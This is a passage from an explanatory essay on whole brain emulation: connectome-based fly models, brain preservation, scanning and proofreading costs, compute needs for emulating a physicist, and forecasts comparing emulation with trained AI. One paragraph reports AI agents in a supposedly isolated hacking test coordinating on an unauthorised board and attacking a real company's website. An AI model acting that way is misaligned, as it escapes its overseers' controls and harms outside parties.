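However, the modellers kept needing to know what the circuits do. Minnick's team could see that the simulated sense of smell was broken because other scientists had measured how many Kenyon cells respond in living flies. Muñoz Arias switched two neurons from inhibitory to excitatory because experiments had shown that they excite the flight muscles' motor neurons. These repairs were to components, and a scan that reliably recorded neurotransmitters and electrical connections might have made them unnecessary. But nobody would have known the repairs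 were needed without knowing what normal activity looks like, and no such measurements exist for most of the human cortex.

The behaviours that came from the wiring were also mostly reflexes and commands that every fly has. Muñoz Arias found that sugar still activated MN9 when he shuffled a neuron's partners among cells of the same type, but barely or not at all when he shuffled the synapse counts. A rule that holds for whole cell types helps anyone trying to copy a typical fly, but an exceptional physicist differs from other people in finer details, including whatever changes decades of study made to her synapses. Experiments on innate reflexes can't show whether a copy would keep those details.

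A trained fly could provide that evidence. Researchers could teach it to avoid an odour that most flies like, and others could then scan its brain and build a model without being told which odour it was. If the model avoided the same odour, they would have copied something specific to that fly. Nobody has yet reported doing this.

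## What it would take to scan and run one chosen person

Unlike a trained fly, a physicist would have to consent to being scanned. She would also have to be dead before the detailed scan began, because every instrument that can pick out synapses throughout a brain works only on dead tissue. Her thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that mapping her synapses would take images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. No instrument can achieve that deep inside a living head. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells in a live mouse only to a depth of about a millimetre. Electrons pass through only very thin slices of tissue. X-rays pass through easily, but the doses needed for that resolution would destroy living cells. MRI is harmless, but an ordinary scan averages together some 70,000 neurons in each cubic millimetre.

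### Finding a volunteer

When the heart stops, the brain's fine structure begins to break down within minutes, and its smallest blood vessels soon block up. Technicians therefore have to start pumping a fixative, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the arteries almost immediately. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a way to do this and then cool the brain for long-term storage. In 2018 their method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig's brain so well that judges could follow the connections in sample images. The pig was alive and under anaesthetic when the procedure began, and was killed by it.

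A person who wanted equally good preservation would probably need a planned death. Laws that allow assisted dying usually restrict it to patients who are terminally ill or suffering unbearably, so a healthy 40-year-old physicist couldn't volunteer. Perhaps two of the world's hundred best physicists die in a typical year, some of them suddenly, or after a stroke or years of dementia. A project that wanted to copy one of the hundred would have to wait for someone who has a fatal illness that spares the brain, can choose the time of death, and wants a copy to exist. It might easily end up with an elderly physicist from outside the top hundred.

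Preserving a brain should cost far less than scanning one, so a project could store hundreds of brains and choose among them decades later, when it was clearer whose work had lasted. It could also wait to cut the brains until neuroscientists knew which molecules to measure.

Consent is a harder problem. Technicians get only one chance to scan each brain, so they would want to practise on mice, then monkeys, then people not chosen for their talent, who would be giving up their brains just so the technicians could practise. Even a later volunteer would be consenting for someone else, the copy, who would remember signing the form but might not want to exist a hundred times over or restart from the same saved state every morning.

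These requirements rule out most of the people enthusiasts would most like to copy. John von Neumann was buried in 1957. A pathologist removed Albert Einstein's brain several hours after his death in 1955, preserved it in formalin and divided it into about 240 blocks. The blocks still show many of the cells, but the delay and the crude preservation damaged the synapses, and nobody can work out from the remains how strongly one neuron affected another. Einstein's papers don't fill the gap, because many different brains could have produced the same papers. A clone of Einstein would have none of his memories or training.

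### Slicing, swelling and tracing

Once the physicist is dead and her brain is fixed, the project has to choose how to photograph it. Electron microscopy has the longest track record. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller beams, which scan neighbouring patches of a slice at once. Allowing for downtime, each machine records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, so twenty machines at the higher rate would need four years. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts a human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a project would need roughly 30,000 electron microscopes to finish one within ten years. The images would also be grey, showing the shapes of cells but very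 little of their chemistry.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue instead of using a finer beam. Technicians soak thin sections of tissue in the ingredients of a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, and attach the tissue's proteins to the gel. They then loosen the tissue with heat or chemicals and add water, which makes the gel swell and pulls the proteins apart while roughly keeping their arrangement. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but after sixteenfold swelling they can separate points that were originally less than 20 nanometres apart. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used a version called LICONN to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex.

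Expansion also lets researchers stain particular proteins in different colours. Tavakoli's team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein that forms electrical junctions between glial cells. Maps with these labels could supply some of the information that the fly modellers had to add by hand. But nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain. A slight distortion in one gel also makes it hard to match its fibres to those in the next.

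Matching fibres from slice to slice is the slowest part. A one-millimetre length of axon crosses 50,000 slices at a spacing of 20 nanometres, and one torn slice can make the software lose the axon or join it to a neighbour. In 2024 Harvard and Google researchers published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. The sample was less than a millionth of a brain, and its data filled 1.4 million gigabytes. People spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron they checked, and had finished 104 of roughly 16,000 when the map came out. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

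The first of two ways to reduce this labour is better software. Google's PATHFINDER generates many possible ways of joining the fragments, then uses a network trained on corrected neurons to reject shapes that no real neuron would have. Its developers reported that it lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in an hour.

The second is to give each neuron its own barcode. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination. Technicians stain the proteins, and software can then match fragments of the same neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

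Barcodes would work less well for the physicist, because living cells have to make the proteins. She would need an experimental gene treatment throughout her brain before she died, and the treatment might change the mind being copied. A virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. A stored brain can't make new proteins, so a project that preserves people now and scans them later will have to rely on the software.

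### From a mouse to a person

Published prices for all this differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they cover different things.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* (2023) found that proofreading an electron-microscope map of a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024) puts the cost at $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives a figure of $10 billion over about 15 years. The New York Times (April 2025) reported that mapping a mouse brain would still take decades or centuries with the methods then in use.

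Schons argued in 2026 that $100 million and about five years could be enough to produce a mouse connectome. Nearly all the saving comes from proofreading. He reports that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Later in the article, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

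For a human brain, he multiplies by about 1,000 and gets roughly $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, because the microscopes could be reused. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, proofreading alone would still cost about $180 billion, so his figure depends on software becoming much better than PATHFINDER. His optimistic estimate for a complete human emulation is tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, but he warns that it could easily cost ten times as much and take decades longer.

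A summary by Zanichelli and colleagues also uses $100 billion as a budget for a human connectome, not as a forecast of its cost. A line on the summary's chart of cost per neuron marks the price at which that budget would cover all 86 billion neurons, about $1.16 each. Recent projects on small animals have cost around $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

The lowest figure, about $4 billion, comes from a memo posted on an internet forum in 2026. Its author wrote the main text with help from an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices, so its figures need checking. The calculation starts with LICONN, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast. An instrument with ExA-SPIM's speed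 and LICONN's detail would need about 16,000 years, so 16,000 of them could finish in one year. At up to $250,000 each, they would cost up to $4 billion.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, in E11 Bio's breakdown | 2023 | Mouse connectome with electron microscopes and manual proofreading | $8–22 billion |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse connectome with mostly automatic proofreading | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions |
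| Schons | 2026 | First human connectome, scaled up from the mouse | About $100 billion |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2025 | Budget threshold for a human connectome | $100 billion |
| Forum memo | 2026 | Microscopes for a one-year human scan | About $4 billion |

Nobody has built the microscope that the memo assumes. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues call far too coarse for tracing every neuron. The $4 billion also excludes staff, storage, proofreading and rehearsals, and each extra round of protein staining requires imaging the brain again. Estimated the same way, the microscopes for a mouse scan would cost less than $2 million. That is a tiny part of Schons's figure, so most of the cost must come from other things.

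Most of the memo's inputs match Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, but it contains several mistakes. Its author writes as if twenty electron microscopes had already scanned a mouse brain in four years, but this was only a projection. In one appendix, the author allows 6.5 hours to image a cubic millimetre, a thousand times the volume that LICONN imaged in that time. The author also gives the width of a one-millimetre cube after sixteenfold expansion as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6. These mistakes don't change the $4 billion figure, but they are a good reason to recalculate the memo's conclusions about computing.

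### Arithmetic and memory

A computer would have to run the scan of the physicist. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues worked out a moderately detailed case, with five sections per neuron, described by equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, and synapses that follow Tsodyks and Markram's model. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times per second of brain time.

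The memo's author took the detailed numbers from the data published with their study. A synapse needs about 8 operations per step and a neuron about 345. With 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the total per second is:

- synapses: 8 × 10,000 × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹
- neurons: 345 × 10,000 × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the arithmetic, which totals about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Schons gives about 10¹⁹. But Zanichelli and colleagues' case leaves out lasting changes to synapses, so it describes a frozen emulation. The memo's author estimates that adding them would roughly double the arithmetic, to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and raise the memory from 2.7 petabytes to about 5.

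A typical neuron fires about once a second, so nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates would record no new spike. The computer can skip those updates because a synapse recovers along a known curve between spikes. When the next spike arrives, the computer can calculate how far the synapse has recovered, much as a bank can work out a year's interest without checking the account every second.

By the figures above, this can reduce the frozen emulation's total by a factor of at most about 47, because the neurons still need updating at every step, which alone takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a reduction of several orders of magnitude even in their detailed case, which is more than these figures allow. The memo assumes a factor of 25, which is more believable and brings the total with learning down to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

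Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 130 trillion operations of this kind a second if it stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The chip also has faster circuits for AI, but brain simulations can't use them. About 9,000 H100s could therefore do the arithmetic at normal human speed. The memo's appendix gives 5,000 because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice.

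Memory takes more chips than arithmetic does. A spike could reach any synapse at any moment, so every synapse's settings have to stay in the chips' fast memory. Even stored as 16-bit numbers, the settings fill about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running the physicist would take nearly 44,000 chips.

The memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. To get below 40,000, engineers would have to delete the weakest synapses. Removing a little under half would leave 2 petabytes, which fills 25,000 chips, a figure the author rounds down to 20,000. Nobody has shown that a brain model still works after such pruning. Pruning is especially risky with a chosen person, because a synapse that is weak today may be part of an idea the person has only half learned.

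El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has more than 5.4 petabytes of memory, enough to hold one unpruned copy.

### A hundred microseconds per step

An emulation has 100 microseconds to finish each 0.1-millisecond step at human speed, and 100/s microseconds at s times human speed. In that time, the chips must update the neurons, process any synapses that have received spikes, and send one another the new spikes.

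With the brain split across 20,000 H100 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating them once takes about 1.5 billion operations, or 11 microseconds at the chip's top rate. At five times human speed, each time step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. The limit is therefore about five times human speed, according to the memo.

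That limit is probably too generous. If the whole job keeps 9,000 chips busy at normal speed, 20,000 chips can run it only about twice as fast. Memory access also limits the speed. By the memo's figures, a chip must read and rewrite 64 bytes of memory for each arriving spike. With 170 trillion synapses each receiving about one spike a second, this comes to 11 petabytes a second. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second if the data were in order, but only 6 to 18 when it is scattered across memory. Even with half the synapses gone, this would limit the physicist to between one and three times human speed.

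In a computer that fills a building, signals between chips would arrive only about 700 times sooner than signals crossing a brain, because they have much farther to travel. Light in a glass fibre takes about 1.5 microseconds to cross 300 metres, and a fast nerve signal takes a millisecond to cross a brain. Enthusiasts sometimes claim that an emulation could think two million times as fast as a person, but that figure only compares the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, with that of the fastest nerve signals, about 150 metres a second. The chips also need time to calculate. At two million times human speed, each step would last 50 trillionths of a second, and an H100 would have to update all the neurons it simulates about ten times per clock cycle.

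This design is also far from reaching a thousand times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical, because each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, less time than one message takes to cross the network. Engineers could loosen that particular limit by having chips save up their spikes and exchange them every ten steps or so, since many signals in a real brain take a millisecond or more to get from one cell to another. This wouldn't work for electrical junctions, which act almost immediately.

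### The price of an hour's thought

Now take the memo's central figures at face value and run 100 copies of the physicist at five times human speed. They need 100 × 20,000 = 2 million chips. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly what cloud companies charge, this costs $4 million an hour, or about $35 billion a year. In each hour, the copies do 500 hours of thinking, so an hour of thought costs $8,000. The memo's author values a senior professional's time at about $200 an hour. (AI systems are cheaper still, and the gap matters a great deal to whether anyone would pay for an emulation.)

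Running a copy faster lowers the price per hour of thought. Hanson assumed that cost would be roughly proportional to speed, but a copy needs the same memory whether it thinks quickly or slowly. The same 20,000 chips therefore cost $40,000 per hour of thought at normal speed and $8,000 at five times that speed. If memory traffic limits the copy to between one and three times human speed, the price is roughly $13,000 to $40,000. A slow, cheap retirement would also be harder to arrange than Hanson supposed, unless the owner kept the retired copy on disk most of the time.

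The $8,000 covers an hour of brain activity, whether the copy is awake or asleep. If a faithful copy needs eight hours of sleep in every 24, a waking hour costs $12,000, though restarting a rested copy for each short task would avoid this. A $100 billion scan adds about $2,300 an hour when spread over ten years of thinking by 100 copies.

Those 2 million chips would be about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, according to a forecast used in the memo. Running a thousand copies, the number in the earlier example of the ten-year research project, would take half of that stock.

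### Simulations the size of a human brain

Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a person has, or nearly. In 2021 Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Japan published a model of the human cerebellum, which helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. The model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on 82,944 processors of the K computer, 578 times slower than a real cerebellum, and reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The team generated the connections at random, using average densities and distances from anatomical studies.

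The Fudan University simulation covered the whole brain but had only 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number in the calculation above. Its processors' combined memory was about a ninth of the 2 petabytes that even the pruned version of the physicist needs. At its fastest, it ran 65 times slower than a brain, so it would have to run at least 325 times as fast to reach the memo's target of five times human speed.

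This simulation came closer to modelling a particular person, but its wiring was based on scans that divided one researcher's brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each with room for about two million neurons. The scans showed only roughly how strongly the cubes were connected, so the program generated the connections between individual neurons without data on them. The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those from a real scanner, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Each of those signals averages over a huge number of neurons, so a vast number of different wirings would fit equally well. Whatever the researcher remembers about his childhood or his work depends on details that the scans didn't record and the simulation therefore can't contain.

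Better data won't immediately produce copies of individuals either. Schons expects modellers to combine measurements from many brains to get enough coverage, so the first human emulations would not be copies of any specific person. Little of the recorded activity would come from the physicist's own neurons, because surgeons using fine probes have recorded only up to about 100 neurons at once in patients, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

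### Better chips and simpler neurons

Each copy would need fewer chips if they had more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them have as much memory as 20,000 H100s. But each would hold 3.6 times as many neurons, so the physicist would think more slowly unless each chip also calculated and fetched data 3.6 times as fast. Adding more chips would speed up the copy, because each would have fewer neurons to update, until the messages between chips took up most of each step.

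Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons, could change more. Intel's Hala Point system supports up to 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run them 20 times faster than a brain. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these machines for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip is faster still, with analogue circuits that behave like neurons running about a thousand times faster than normal. Each chip has 512 neurons, so a human brain would need about 168 million chips, and the wires between them would have to carry signals fast enough to match the chips' speed.

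Simpler neuron models might help most with speed. The simple neurons in Shiu's fly model need only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-section kind. Updating them would take almost none of the time in each step. Memory traffic and messages would then limit speed, and if engineers solved the memory traffic problem, an emulation might approach a hundred times human speed.

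The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain's performance at its tasks, given the right software. Eight H100 chips can do that. Running the physicist on eight chips instead of 20,000 would require finding out which details of her brain she can do without. Engineers who had copied her brain without understanding it would have to remove details and see which abilities she lost.

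## Whether AI built by other means arrives first

Premise 5 is that copying a brain is easier than designing artificial intelligence, or will happen sooner. Hanson's 1994 argument for it depends on whether designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If it is, he argued, computers as powerful as a brain will be on sale long before anyone can program them to think. Anyone who has good models of small brain units by then can run a copy of a brain on such a computer, so emulation will come before designed AI.

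### Why the programmers looked late

Hanson later tried to estimate how long AI built by other means would take. He asked people who had worked on AI for at least 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past 20. They typically said 5–10%, and at that rate the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019), Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century. He argued that progress rarely comes in big jumps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly, and the most famous papers in any academic field collect only a small share of its citations. He noted that earlier waves of excitement about AI had also rested on impressive demonstrations. He thought intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, so no single discovery would supply it.

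Hanson's estimate depends on how accurately researchers judged how far they still had to go. When surveys asked researchers directly for a date, they usually said 40 or 50 years. Hanson distrusted those answers because they changed with the wording. People gave much later dates for when most workers would lose their jobs than for when computers could do nearly everything. This sensitivity to wording is also a reason to distrust the answers he preferred.

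Shulman's joint work with Anna Salamon asked whether people could make emulation come first, though he is sometimes counted among those who expected that it would. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon explained why they might want to. Copied people would be more familiar than an invented mind, and they would have time to think. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and could run copies at a thousand times human speed, its copied researchers would have 4,000 years to work out how to build AI safely. At one to five times human speed, which present chips might allow, they would have 4 to 20 years. Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons, and all of these also help people build brain-like AI.

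Others thought AI built by other means would obviously arrive first. In an online debate, one participant argued that engineering nearly always beats wholesale copying, since engineers built aircraft without scanning a bird. His opponent replied that an abacus is easier to make than Stonehenge but didn't necessarily come first, because something easy to build can still come late if nobody knows what to build.

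*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked AI researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Most did not include brain emulation. Among people at conferences on general AI, 46% did, but none of the respondents from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors did.

### Half a copy may be enough

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepted that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He still doubted that a faithful copy would come first. Researchers could probably make a cruder copy, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before they could make a faithful one. Even before that, their work would probably lead to brain-inspired AI, which borrows a few of the brain's principles and ignores the biological detail. He disliked this prospect because the builders might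 succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

An essay posted on an internet forum in September 2026 turned Bostrom's worry into a case against emulation research. It argues that copying a brain means reproducing many things, including fast electrical signals, chemical signals, changes in gene activity and the growth of new connections. Some are far harder to measure because they are smaller, slower, rarer or deeper in the brain, so, according to the essay, researchers will master them one at a time over many years. Well before they master them all, they will have some of what makes human brains so capable. The essay calls anything of this kind a partial emulation, even if it is only an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. It argues that AI companies can enlarge that part and train it to do useful work without the missing parts, because they aren't trying to produce a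 person.

A reader objected that nobody should fear an emulated mouse. The essay's author answered that the danger lay in what other people would do with it. They could make the simulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it like any other network.

The essay also considers a project that copies a brain without extracting any principles. The author thinks this would fail, because the team would need to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex. Leaving the slow processes of learning out of the copy would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading. But the copy might be accurate for only half a minute, and the author guesses that it would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

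The reader who saw no danger in an emulated mouse also said that AI companies were making rapid progress anyway, so a little help from neuroscience would hardly matter. The author replied that anyone who wants emulations in a world full of AI must believe that human brains can do something valuable that AI can't. If that is true, whoever learns to copy a brain has learned how to put that ability into a computer, where AI developers can use it too, and if it is false, there is little reason to copy the brain.

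This reply assumes that the missing ability would appear before the copy was complete. But the ability might depend on so many parts working together that it appears only when the copy is nearly finished. Past experience doesn't show which is true. The author concedes that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. At least one company is betting that it will contribute more. According to the essay, Flourish has raised $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

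Byrnes, who argued in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that people copying a brain would need to understand its circuits, agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. But he disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In his view, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the part AI developers would want. Thousands of small studies have already examined its typical circuits, so a map of the whole brain would add little to that knowledge. Other regions, such as the hypothalamus, control innate drives through a few thousand groups of neurons that each do something different. Specialist laboratories work out about ten of these groups a year, so they would need centuries to finish. A connectome would help them choose where to look first, and might help people design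 an AI with decent motives.

The author answered that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that AI safety researchers have often promised a large gain in safety for a small acceleration and been wrong. Byrnes still seems right about maps alone. The fly models show how much a map leaves out, including a learning algorithm. The objection applies better to the molecular "compiler" that Kording and colleagues propose, which is meant to supply the working rules that a map lacks.

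### Training avoids the theory too

Hanson compared two ways to get intelligent software. One is to write it, which requires understanding, and the other is to port it from a brain, which supposedly doesn't. Most of today's AI was developed in a third way.

The makers of a large language model start with a network of artificial neurons whose connection strengths are random numbers. They feed in a passage of text and have the network guess the next word. A program then calculates, for each of the billions of connection strengths, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the guess. It adjusts them all a little and repeats the process with more text, until the network has processed trillions of words. Later the makers reward useful answers, correct proofs and working programs. They choose the network's layout and the training method, but they don't write the procedures the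 network ends up using, and nobody can fully read those procedures afterwards.

Bostrom's list of routes to superintelligence included a similar one, in which huge amounts of computing power make up for a lack of insight. He had in mind programs that imitate evolution, and he estimated that replaying the evolution of intelligence would take more computing power than would be available for a century. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explained in 2014 why training could take far less. When an animal changes, evolution selects only on how well the whole animal does, whereas training calculates a useful adjustment for every number in the network at once. For a network with ten billion numbers, training might be up to ten billion times as efficient.

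Emulation has lost its main advantage, because trained networks also work without a theory of intelligence. Their makers know exactly how each artificial neuron responds, because they specified it. They can also save every connection strength without killing anyone, and make identical copies of the file. Someone copying a brain can do none of this.

The results of 2026 weaken one argument for emulation, which is that these networks learned from human writing and may be unable to progress beyond it. That doubt was reasonable in 2023.

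### What trained systems can do, and where they fail

METR tests AI systems by measuring the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

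Mathematics, the field where a thousand copied experts looked most useful, has changed even faster. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

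Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic added that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason to treat them cautiously.

People still often have to help these systems. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's staff had stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These tests suggest that AI was still weak at choosing what to try and recognising a good result, the abilities that make an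 exceptional physicist worth copying.

Trained models can also be copied in large numbers, as enthusiasts hoped to do with physicists. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms in September 2026, though an agent isn't the equal of an emulated physicist. No such emulation exists yet, and by the figures in the forum memo on running a physicist, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000.

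Some AI agents have cooperated in ways their makers didn't want. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, supposedly in isolation from one another. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the real website of another company, Hugging Face. Shulman hoped that examiners could test one saved mind thoroughly and then trust its copies, but the copies would also have any fault that the examiners missed.

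davidad didn't know whether a frozen emulation, one that couldn't learn, would be useful. Today's AI models are similar, because their connection strengths normally stay fixed once they are in use. They get by with written notes, and their makers train a new version every few months. Their results suggest that a frozen emulation could be very useful for work that takes hours, provided it had already learned a great deal. But it would be competing with AI models that are much cheaper.

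### Copying a person from her words

A cheaper way to copy a particular person is to give a language model a record of what they have said or chosen and have it answer as they would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model given a person's transcript matched their answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers described the models as 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

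Olivier Toubia and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with about 2,000 people who had each answered some 500 questions. Their group then ran a harder test, with 19 new studies measuring 164 attitudes and choices. The correlation between people's answers and those of their "digital twins" averaged only about 0.2. The twins were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the individual.

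The two kinds of result are compatible. Most people give similar answers to many questions, so a model can score well by predicting how people generally answer. The correlation measures how well the model predicts the ways one person differs from the rest, which are what make an exceptional person valuable. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in those differences.

A larger model called Centaur learned from more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues reported in 2025 that it predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models did in nearly every experiment. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that Centaur doesn't think as people do. When he tested its short-term memory, it recalled 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur predicts human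 choices without reproducing what causes them, which makes it a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

More data will improve these models. A physicist who recorded every conversation, draft and crossed-out calculation for ten years might leave enough to train a very good imitation of her taste in problems. The record still wouldn't contain anything she knew but never expressed. If the imitation solved a problem that she couldn't, the ability would have come from the underlying AI. Many buyers wouldn't care, because they would have a capable machine with something like her judgment, and the physicist would still be alive to correct it.

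### When people expect each to arrive

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) presents the best-known model of when emulation might arrive. Sandberg assumed that an emulation needs a powerful enough computer, a project that can afford it, a scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He simulated 100,000 futures. For each one, he randomly drew the necessary level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and dates for the scanner and the neuroscience, within limits he considered reasonable. The emulation arrived once the last requirement was met.

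Of the model's futures that produced an emulation, a quarter had done so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had one before 2040. These figures assume that emulation is possible. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should treat it with great caution.

In 56% of Sandberg's futures, the computer arrived last. But at around $30,000 a chip, the 20,000 to 44,000 chips in the last section's calculation would now cost $600 million to $1.3 billion, roughly the top of his range. So the hardware for a moderately detailed emulation more or less exists, but the scanner and the necessary neuroscience don't. Sandberg pointed out that when the hardware is ready first, a breakthrough in neuroscience could come with little warning, after decades in which the field seemed stuck. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run many copies at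 once.

Neuroscientists are more pessimistic. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 of them. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

Schons is the most optimistic of the recent forecasters. He thinks a project with about $100 million could produce a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives similar timing but puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. If such an emulation works, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s, though he says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute at MIT expect the mouse's wiring map alone to take another 10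 to 15 years.

Forecasts for AI differ even more, partly because people define the goal differently. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools public predictions, forecast the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI would be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

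| Source | What it forecasts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
| AI Impacts' interview with Hanson, 2019 | Human-level AI | After 2119, at the earliest |
| Schons, 2026 | First human emulation, on optimistic assumptions | Late 2040s |
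| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever comes | 50% by 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Human emulation | 2125 |

Going by forecasts made since 2025, emulation will arrive before AI built by other means only if the most optimistic date for emulation is right and AI takes at least as long as the slower forecasters expect. Even then, the first emulation would probably not be the copy of one exceptional person that the argument requires.

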